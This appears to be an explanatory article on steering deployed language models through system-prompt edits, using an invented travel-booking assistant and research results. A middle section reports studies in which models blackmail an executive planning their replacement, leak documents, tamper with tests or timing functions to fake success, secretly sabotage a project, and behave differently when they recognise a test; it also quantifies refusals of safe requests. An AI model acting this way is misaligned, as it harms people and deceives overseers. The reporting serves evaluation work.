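# Controlling a deployed language model by editing its system prompt

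## What a system prompt is and why deployers depend on it

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a company puts ahead of every conversation its customers have with a language model. Some model makers call it the developer message. The company that trains and serves the model is the provider. The deployer builds a product, such as a help desk or a coding tool, on that model and writes the system prompt. The user types into the product. When the product misbehaves, the deployer usually edits the system prompt. An edit meant to correct one particular behavior is called a prompt patch.

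### How a request is put together

A language model takes a stretch of text and continues it. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a model first learns to predict the next word of a document, and at this stage it follows instructions poorly. The provider then trains it further, partly on people's rankings of sample replies, until it tends to follow the instructions in its input. The model's context window, which Anthropic compares to a working memory, is the amount of text it can take in at once.

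The model keeps nothing between one request and the next, so software has to fill that window again every time the user sends a message. Take an invented company, Fernway Travel, whose booking assistant runs on this system prompt:

```
1. You are the booking assistant for Fernway Travel. Help customers
   find, book and change flights and hotel stays.
2. Take prices and availability only from search_trips. Never
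   estimate a price.
3. Before calling book_trip, show the total price and the
   cancellation terms, and wait for the customer to agree.
4. Answer questions about refunds from the fare rules supplied
   with the request.
5. Keep replies under 120 words unless the customer asks for more.
```

A customer holds a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon and wants to cancel. The request that reaches the model has up to six parts.

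| Part | Who supplies it | In this request |
|---|---|---|
| Provider instructions | Provider | General rules of conduct, which Fernway cannot edit |
| System prompt | Deployer | The five lines above |
| Tool descriptions | Deployer, or the maker of the tool | What search_trips, book_trip and cancel_trip do, and what input each one needs |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer's software, from a store of texts | The fare rules for the Lisbon ticket |
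| Conversation history | User and model | Earlier messages, in which the customer gave a booking number |
| User message | User | "I can't fly on Friday. Do I get my money back?" |

The order of the parts varies between providers, and some providers add no text of their own to the request, relying on what they trained into the model. Most parts have a role label, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The provider's servers convert all the parts and their labels into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Training teaches the model to give more weight to text labelled system, but no mechanism forces it to obey that text. Providers also train the model to follow an order of priority, called the instruction hierarchy, when the parts conflict.

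Each request is built from scratch, so an edit to the system prompt can take effect at the next message, even halfway through a conversation. The history will still contain replies that the model wrote under the old prompt.

### What an edit changes

Suppose the assistant sometimes tells customers with non-refundable tickets that they will get a refund. Fernway's staff add a sixth line to the system prompt: "Do not promise refunds." This changes the text the model reads before it answers the next customer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds.

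Write $x$ for the whole assembled request, $y$ for the reply and $\theta$ for the weights. The model produces the reply one token at a time, and the probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A prompt patch changes $x$, while fine-tuning, which is further training on the deployer's own examples, changes $\theta$. Both change the probabilities, but neither can be expected to reduce the probability of a bad reply to zero. For example, the sixth line might cut false promises from 40 to 5 in every 1,000 such conversations (invented figures). An employee who tried the new prompt twice and saw two good replies would learn very little, because the old prompt would pass the same test 92% of the time.

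In the formula, every token of every reply depends on all of $x$, so the sixth line can also affect the reply when a customer asks about hotels, or when a customer with a fully refundable ticket asks the same question about Friday. The customer with the refundable ticket may now get a vaguer answer than before.

Deployers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature setting, which makes the model favor its most probable words, but they cannot remove it. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide says that behavior also changes between model snapshots, the fixed, dated versions of a model that a deployer can name in its requests. A prompt edit that works on one snapshot may have a different effect on the next.

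### Who controls what

The provider controls the model's weights, including what the model has learned about which text to follow, and decides how long the model stays available. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but the notice for a preview model may be as short as two weeks. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool, because it could not be confident that the new owner would keep to OpenAI's terms. The proposed shutoff date was eleven weeks away.

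The deployer controls most of the text between the provider's instructions and the user's message, but not always its exact wording, since a retrieved web page or tool output may contain text that someone else wrote. The user controls the message and any attachments, and therefore much of the conversation history.

Apart from the system prompt, a deployer can change the product's behavior in five main ways:

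- Fine-tuning needs a set of good examples, and Google Cloud suggests 100 or more. The result belongs to one base model, so the deployer has to repeat the work when that model retires.
- Input and output filters are pieces of code, or second models, that check messages on the way in and replies on the way out. They add delay, block some harmless text, and miss what their authors did not foresee.
- Tool permissions settle which actions the model can take at all. If Fernway withholds cancel_trip, no customer can talk the assistant into canceling a trip, but the assistant can still write that it has done so.
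- Retrieval puts relevant documents into the request, which spares the model from relying on memory. Anthropic points out that it works only as well as the document store and the passages the search brings back.
- Choice of model can make a problem disappear without any edit. A more capable model usually costs more, and the deployer has to retest every prompt it wrote for the old one.

### How far the prompt is the main control

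Deployers may often treat the system prompt as their main control, since editing it takes almost no effort and the change takes effect at once. Confirming this would require evidence of what deployers do.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or in a pilot. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without any weight tuning. The 70% in the paper's abstract refers to these interviews, not the survey. Seventeen teams used closed models, whose weights the provider does not release, so a team can tune one only if the provider or a partner sells tuning as a service.

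Survey respondents reported how they wrote the prompts for 53 systems; this question, like all the others, was optional. They had written the prompt by hand for 34% of the systems and drafted it by hand with a model's help for another 45%, which add up to the study's figure of 79%. Only 9%, or about five systems, used a prompt optimizer, software that automatically rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best on some measure. One of the 20 interviewed teams had explored such a tool.

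The teams' reasons were practical. They reported that tuning takes a lot of work and has to be repeated for each new version of the base model. Two teams had found that off-the-shelf models already did what they needed. For prompts, they preferred methods that they could control and interpret, and that let them try changes quickly. Six teams did tune. Five of them trained on example replies, and four of those five combined the tuned model with untuned ones. The sixth, which worked on scientific discovery, used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Teams that need fast responses may be an exception to the general preference, since three of the four teams with a firm limit on response time tuned their models. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion.

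Prompts also vary widely in length. Of the 33 systems for which respondents gave a length, just over half had system prompts of fewer than 500 tokens (roughly 300 English words), and four had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. The interviews suggest that prompts of that length grow gradually as teams add guardrails, exceptions and company policy, so they consist largely of accumulated patches.

These numbers may not hold for deployers in general. The interviewers started with their own professional network and moved outward from there, and most of the teams were in the Americas. Companies with strict policies declined to take part. The survey went out through a Berkeley summit, an online course, a practitioners' meetup and social media, so its respondents probably overrepresent the same circles. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of prevalence.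 The results are also a year old, and OpenAI will shut down o3, one of the models the teams named, on December 11, 2026. The study recorded what teams chose but did not measure whether their prompts worked.

Since those interviews, OpenAI has begun phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, one of the alternatives. On May 7, 2026, it stopped letting organizations start fine-tuning if they had never done it before. On July 2, it also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can no longer create new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

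OpenAI will keep existing fine-tuned models running until their base models go, which sounds like a long reprieve and mostly isn't one. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o follow on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last training date, and their fine-tuned versions go with them. Those five are all the base models that OpenAI listed as open to fine-tuning in its guide. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but that is a matter for OpenAI's sales team. (OpenAI also set November 30, 2026 as the end of its hosted store for reusable prompts, so deployers now keep that text in their own code.)

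*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's emailed explanation that newer models follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". A provider that wants to stop running an expensive service has an interest in that view, and Sawers wrote for Tessl, a company that sells tooling for the layer around the model. Still, the explanation agrees with what the interviewed teams had reported a year earlier. It is also a change of position for OpenAI, whose own guide lists correcting instruction-following failures among the best uses of fine-tuning. Deployers now have to patch those failures in the prompt.

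Other providers vary in how much fine-tuning they offer. Anthropic does not currently offer it through its own interface, though customers can ask about it. On Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* as of July 2026 was Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. The other text models listed were Amazon's own and Meta's Llama. Google still sells several kinds of tuning for its Gemini models, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available in May 2026, with gated access. Deployers have more options if they use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In March 2026, AWS added managed tuning for 12 more of these models, including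 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, according to its *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*.

So deployers can still tune a model if they choose one that supports it, but they still face the drawback that the interviewed teams complained of. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one Google customer described running a product on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down in June 2026. Google did not yet offer tuning for any successor. The customer could at least have carried a system prompt over to the new model, even if it then needed rewriting.

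This evidence supports a limited version of the claim, which is that most deployers on record change the prompt, and few change the weights, when they want a model to write something different. It doesn't show that the prompt makes their products reliable. For reliability, Pan and colleagues found that teams restricted what their agents could do and checked their work. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a predefined workflow. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. One team's agent could read production systems but not alter them, and wrote bug reports for engineers to act on. Other teams ran an agent's changes through rule-based checks in a sealed test environment first, or gave the agent only the permissions of the employee using it. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own staff, where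 mistakes do less harm and someone is nearby to catch them.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams get their reliability mainly from the design of the whole system, which includes limits on tools, steps and autonomy as well as the prompt. This conclusion rests on the teams' own accounts, and nobody tested it by removing the limits from some of the systems and counting the additional failures. Fernway's booking process shows how such a limit can help. The third line of its prompt asks the assistant to wait for the customer's agreement before booking, which makes waiting likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the booking system instead rejects every call to book_trip that arrives without a click on a confirmation button, no trip gets booked without the click, however the model responds to line 3. Fernway can't prevent the refund promise this way, because the harm comes entirely from what the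 assistant tells the customer. It can edit the prompt or check the replies before customers see them.

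## Deciding whether a prompt edit is the right fix

Whether Fernway should edit its prompt depends on why the assistant promises refunds. Line 4 already tells it to answer refund questions from the fare rules supplied with the request. If the retrieval software didn't supply those rules, adding a sixth line that forbids promises would hide the fault, and customers would get an evasive answer instead of a wrong one. If the rules were in the request and the model contradicted them, an edit might help, or the model might be too weak to read a fare table. A customer's complaint looks the same in these cases, so the staff have to test for the cause.

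### Finding the cause

Diagnosis starts with the complete request that produced the bad reply, including the retrieved documents and the conversation history. Resending it, say 50 times, shows roughly how often the failure occurs. The checks below are ordered so that an early result can make later checks unnecessary.

1. Would a single occurrence be unacceptable, and does the harm come from an action? If so, the action should be impossible whatever the model writes. The fix is a withheld tool, a narrower permission or a confirmation button. A prompt line is still useful alongside it, so that the assistant can explain the rule to customers and doesn't keep attempting a blocked call.
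2. Does the request contain what the model needs for the right reply? Show it to a colleague who hasn't seen the failure and ask what the reply should be. If the colleague can't tell, either a document is missing, which is a retrieval fault, or the prompt never stated the requirement (one checkable statement of what the output must or must not do). Adding a missing requirement is the best use of a prompt edit.
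3. Can the model do the task at all? Cut the request down to one fare rule and one question. If the model still fails most of the time, more instructions are unlikely to help. The deployer needs a stronger model, a tool that does the hard part, or a smaller task.
4. Does the behavior appear without the system prompt? Send the same messages with the prompt removed, and then to a different model. A behavior that persists without the prompt and changes with the model is probably a habit from training. A prompt line may hold it down, but only a different model or a new version from the provider removes it.
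5. If none of this explains the failure, the prompt asked for the right behavior and a capable model ignored it. Remove the other lines one at a time and measure what changes, a method called ablation, because one of them may be pulling the other way. A prompt edit can work here, though how well depends heavily on the model.

Suppose Fernway's staff review 40 false refund promises from 1,000 conversations (again, invented figures). In 31 of them, the search had fetched the rules for the wrong fare class. Fixing the search should prevent most of those, and a prompt edit is a candidate only for the other nine.

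The causes can overlap. Removing the system prompt also removes any requirement it stated, so a behavior that nobody asked the model to avoid will look like a habit in the fourth check. The practical test is to add the missing line and see whether the behavior stops on the requests where it used to occur.

The third check also needs repeated runs, because one bad reply doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a simulated job on the laptop of a founder who was closing his startup and hiding from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In one run the model deleted the record of the payment at the founder's request. In a neighboring run it worked out that the founder's figure would mislead the investors and refused to send it. So the model could recognize the problem, and a deployer who saw only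 the first run might have replaced it for the wrong reason. Lynch and colleagues argue that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the harm and acts anyway.

### Better judgment or more caution

Many patches are meant to make a model treat two kinds of case differently. For example, "Do not promise refunds" should stop the model from making false promises but still let it confirm real refunds. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether system prompts can make a model refuse unsafe requests and still answer safe ones.

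They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask for clarification
- rely on evidence
- obey higher-ranking instructions
- distrust quoted or retrieved text
- offer safe alternatives
- treat harmful text as material to analyze

Each family came in three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague Refuse prompt told the model to be safety-first. An explicit one listed the kinds of request to decline, and one with a fallback also included instructions for doubtful cases. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested these prompts on 13 models using the same user requests.

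If a prompt makes a model refuse more unsafe requests, the model may have become better at telling them apart, or it may be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and $F$ the share of safe requests that it wrongly refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Then

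$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. It is zero when the model refuses both kinds equally often. The criterion, $c$, measures the model's overall bias against refusing, so a lower $c$ means more refusals of both kinds.

The prompts mostly moved the criterion, which averaged .302 under Refuse prompts and .553 under Answer prompts, with all 13 models shifting in the same direction. Discriminability ($d'$) varied much less, from 2.25 under Evidence prompts to 2.46 under Answer prompts, and most differences between prompt families were too small to distinguish from chance. Making the prompts clearer also mostly moved the criterion, which fell from .506 for vague prompts to .435 for explicit ones and .363 for those with a fallback, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35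 and 2.41. A deployer who replaces a vague safety rule with a detailed one can therefore expect more refusals, but the model won't necessarily be better at choosing which requests to refuse.

To see what this means for users, solve the two definitions for the refusal rates, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$:

$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

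For a model with $d' = 2.4$ under both prompts, the average criteria give these rates:

| Prompt | Criterion | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | .302 | Φ(0.898) = 81.5% | Φ(−1.502) = 6.7% |
| Answer | .553 | Φ(0.647) = 74.1% | Φ(−1.753) = 4.0% |

Switching from the Answer prompt to the Refuse prompt makes the model refuse another 7.4% of unsafe requests and another 2.7% of safe ones. If 50 out of 1,000 requests are unsafe, the model refuses about 4 more unsafe requests and about 25 more safe ones. A deployer that counts only unsafe answers would miss the added refusals of safe requests. Whether the edit is worth it depends on how much harm each unsafe answer does.

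Changing the model can improve both refusal rates. Among the ten open-weight models, which all answered the same 850 requests, average $d'$ ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. A model with $d' = 3.0$ that refuses the same 4.0% of safe requests would refuse about 89% of unsafe ones, compared with 74.1% in the example.

The evidence is weaker for the models that most deployers would want to buy. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. When they compared all 13 models on a common set, which had eight unsafe requests, the effect on the criterion persisted but the individual $d'$ scores changed.

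The judging was also rough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13, labelled each reply without seeing the request. On 105 replies from the three frontier models, the final automated labels matched one human rater's labels 68.6% of the time, and most disagreements were over replies that declined a request but offered safe help. The signal-detection analysis counts such replies as failures to refuse, so a prompt that led a model to redirect harmful requests skillfully could lower the model's score.

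Another reason not to conclude that prompts can't improve judgment is that the prompts in this study set priorities and rules of conduct but didn't give the model facts it lacked. If Fernway's edit explained that fares with a certain code are never refundable, the model could probably tell the two kinds of ticket apart better than before. "Do not promise refunds" contains no such information, so it seems likely to have the same effect as the Refuse prompts.

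### How far a direct prohibition goes

When a model does something seriously wrong, the obvious fix is to add a system prompt line forbidding it. Several groups have measured the effect of such a line by running the same scenario with and without it.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email. The system prompt gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model with a system that had different goals. Anthropic then added three lines to the prompt that prohibited endangering people, using personal affairs as leverage and disclosing confidential information outside the company. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 37% of runs, down from 96%. In a second scenario, where the model could leak documents to a competitor, the leak rate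 fell only from 96% to 75%. The added lines described the misconduct almost exactly, so a missing requirement can't explain why it continued.

These rates measure how well a prohibition holds when everything else in the request encourages the model to break it. They don't predict how often a deployed product would misbehave, because Anthropic's researchers kept rewriting the scenarios until Claude models misbehaved often, and deliberately removed the harmless alternatives. The researchers knew of no case of this misbehavior in real use.

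*From 8B to Frontier*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, tested 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. One condition added a safety instruction to the system prompt. GPT-4o classified the replies.

Other tests concern a more ordinary kind of misconduct, in which a coding model makes its work look correct without doing it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with a timing function to fool the scoring software. To make such cheating easy to count, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the automated tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written description. Since an honest solution must fail these tests, every pass counts as cheating. In all their prompts, they told the model not to modify the tests. In the strictest, they also told it to stop and explain if the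 tests were flawed, and not to tailor the code to flawed tests. For these problems, "without" in the table below means a looser prompt.

*Reward Hacking*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, has similar comparisons for newer Claude models on impossible tasks.

| Model | Misbehavior | Without the instruction | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail | 96% | 37% | Anthropic |
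| Claude Opus 4 | Leaking documents | 96% | 75% | Anthropic |
| GPT-4.1 | Blackmail | 91% | 9% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Blackmail | 95% | 10% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Blackmail | 99% | 64% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leaking documents | 54% | 12% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Blackmail | 94% | 73% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
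| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blackmail | 99% | 85% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| DeepSeek Chat | Blackmail | 72% | 74% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| GPT-5 | Cheating, short problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3 | Cheating, short problems | over 85% | 33% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Cheating, large codebases | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Cheating, large codebases | 55% | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
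| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheating, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheating, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |

A prohibition usually helps, but how much it helps is nearly unpredictable. Much the same instruction nearly stopped blackmail by GPT-4.1 but had no measurable effect on DeepSeek Chat. On short problems, a prompt change took GPT-5 from near-constant cheating to almost none, but a similar change made only a modest difference on large codebases. (The increase for Opus 4.6 on computer tasks could be chance if there were few tasks.) A deployer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another, or even for the same model on a different task.

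Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found the same unevenness across eight settings. In one, a customer service assistant has to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and can improve its score by withholding the link from angry customers. When the researchers forbade the specific trick in each setting, cheating fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated to begin with. Cheating dropped to nearly zero in a sales setting but changed little in the programming ones. The researchers point out that knowing which trick to forbid gave their prompts an unfair advantage. A deployer usually learns of a trick after a model has used it.

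A line in the system prompt can also make a model's behavior worse. *From 8B to Frontier* tested a system prompt that said "all strategies are acceptable", including the use of personal information. Under this prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked documents in every run, up from 54%. In a real product, a line such as "do whatever it takes to close the sale" might have a similar effect, and deleting it would be a better fix than adding a prohibition further down.

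The largest improvement in the replication came from newer models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs under every condition, with or without the safety instruction. A commenter on the post suspected that the models had recognized the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies did identify it as one. Recognizing the test may have lowered these rates. When Anthropic earlier had Claude Opus 4 first decide whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues also report substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they found other failures when they looked for them. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a research project it objected to. If a deployer's current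 model ignores a clear prohibition, switching to a newer one is still worth trying before rewording the prompt a third or fourth time.

### Trained habits and temporary patches

Some of this misbehavior comes from training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each made up of a model and a version its developer had trained further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the further-trained version cheated more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A deployer can't undo that training, but can sometimes suppress its effects with a line in the prompt. Providers do the same with their own products, and in two cases OpenAI used a prompt edit as part of a larger fix.

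OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit with a well-documented cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. By GPT-5.4 the increase was obvious, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. That personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per reply in the rest of ChatGPT.

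The Nerdy prompt, which asked for playful language, couldn't explain why goblins also appeared in conversations that didn't use it. OpenAI traced the problem to training, where the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The model learned the habit under the Nerdy prompt and carried it over to other prompts. As training went on, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

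OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they found it mentioning goblins again, so the company added a line to the developer prompt to suppress them. OpenAI gave no figure for how well the line worked, but it published a command that starts Codex without it, so anyone can compare the model's behavior with and without the line.

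The second case involved more serious behavior and a faster response. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback to the previous version of the model began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

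Accounts of the cause differed at first. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote after the Sunday fix that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) published both versions from a leaked copy. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery", so the old wording seemed to explain the behavior. Willison later added a correction: OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround, and other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

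In its own account, OpenAI blamed the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter, earlier statement from OpenAI, also said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, though it promised changes to both training and system prompts.

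The training explanation is more convincing, because a phrase that was already in the prompt before the trouble started can't easily explain why it started. The phrase could still have made the new model's flattery worse. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to run the old and new models under both the old and new prompts, and neither of its statements includes such a comparison. Deployers can run this test whenever a prompt and a model snapshot change at about the same time, if the old snapshot is still available.

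A provider's patch may also fix a problem only in the provider's own product. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it found that some behaviors had become worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, while it worked on the training. A deployer that builds on either model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that it has the fix. If its users might raise the subject, it has to test for the problems and perhaps write a similar patch.

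### Permissions, exits and filters

Zhong and colleagues also tried changing the models' access to files. When they hid the test files, successful cheating on the large codebases fell to nearly zero, far lower than with their strictest prompt, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered problems. Making the test files read-only restored performance on those problems and stopped the models from tampering with the tests. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but a model could still write code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer.

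Giving the model an acceptable way to stop was nearly as effective for some models. Zhong and colleagues told models to submit a short code asking for human intervention when they found an error in the task, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on large codebases fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested a data-entry task where one of the instruction files was empty, and models often invented an answer for it. When the prompt told them to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate was 7%. This kind of exit worked less well in their programming tasks.

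Giving the assistant a way out of cases it can't handle takes more than a prompt edit. Fernway could add a line telling the assistant to pass the customer to a human agent if the fare rules are missing or don't match the ticket. But unless the software can make the transfer and someone is there to answer, the line would be useless, and the assistant might make another false promise.

Filters are the remaining option for harm that consists of words. Fernway could have a second model compare each reply about refunds with the fare record and hold back any that contradict it. The filter would have its own discriminability and criterion, and its miss rate would depend on the task. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on large codebases. Checking a refund against a fare rule is presumably more like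 the short problems. If the repaired search leaves nine false promises in every 1,000 conversations, a filter that catches 86% would miss about one, and a filter that catches 42% would miss about five.

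## Writing the edit: wording, format and number of rules

After Fernway repairs its search, about nine false refund promises remain in every 1,000 conversations, and a prompt edit is a reasonable way to reduce them. The staff could add a sixth line or rework line 4, write one sentence or five, use capitals, or attach a sample reply. On current models, the phrasing of a single rule usually matters less than prompt writers tend to assume, and the number of rules matters more.

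### How much the wording matters

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Researchers measure it by asking the model the same questions under several versions of a prompt and comparing the scores.

The best-known result comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which varied only superficial formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The largest effect was a swing of 76 percentage points in accuracy, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026). Phrasing also had a large effect on models of that period. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with the worst one.

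Newer models are less sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, and measured how far scores dropped from the original wording to the worst altered version. With paraphrases, the average drop was 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Stray spaces, quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt lowered each of these models' scores by less than 2 points, but lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, by 21.6. Typos, missing small words and words run together lowered the two commercial models' scores more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points. Correcting errors in a prompt may therefore help more than refining its wording, although the researchers altered test questions, not a system prompt. They also ran each version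 only once, so some of the differences are due to chance, and picking the worst of several noisy scores exaggerates the drop.

Results from other recent tests differ on how much sensitivity to wording remains, partly because the tests measure different things. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would deal with first in a series of situations, then asked again with 262 reworded prompts. The rewording did not shift the choices of four models by a statistically reliable amount. Two judges had first removed every rewrite that changed the meaning or a constraint, so the result applies only to careful paraphrases.

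*AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored how unusual it was. Mistral Large 4, the model that rewording affected most, averaged 5.16 under the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 under five others. One of the rewordings said that the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which arguably gave the model an extra hint. A deployer who means only to rephrase a line can easily add a suggestion without noticing.

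### Stable averages and unstable cases

Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in older studies came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 12 phrasings of each test. They scored the answers with the usual mechanical methods, which compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options or search its reply for an exact match. They also had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under mechanical scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across phrasings. When Gemini judged the replies, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of rigid scoring.

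Phrasing had little effect on average correctness but a larger effect on individual answers. Human graders checked two models' replies to 300 questions and found that correctness was the same under all 12 phrasings for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the phrasing. These gains and losses roughly canceled out in the average.

Romanou and colleagues use a formula that separates the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under wording $w$, and 0 if not. Then

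$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_w[Y]\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_w(Y)\big]$$

The first term is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard, and the second is large when rewording a question often changes whether the model gets it right. Suppose a model scores 80% under every wording. If it always gets the same 80% of questions right, the second term is zero. If it instead has an 80% chance of getting each question right under any given wording, the first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A table of averages would be the same in both cases. For the two commercial models, the second term made up more than a quarter of the total, though that figure includes ordinary randomness because it comes from single runs.

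The flips matter to a deployer because each customer gets one reply, not an average. Rigid scoring can also suit a product. If Fernway's website checks for the words "Total price" before it displays a confirmation button, a reply that gives the correct price in different words fails.

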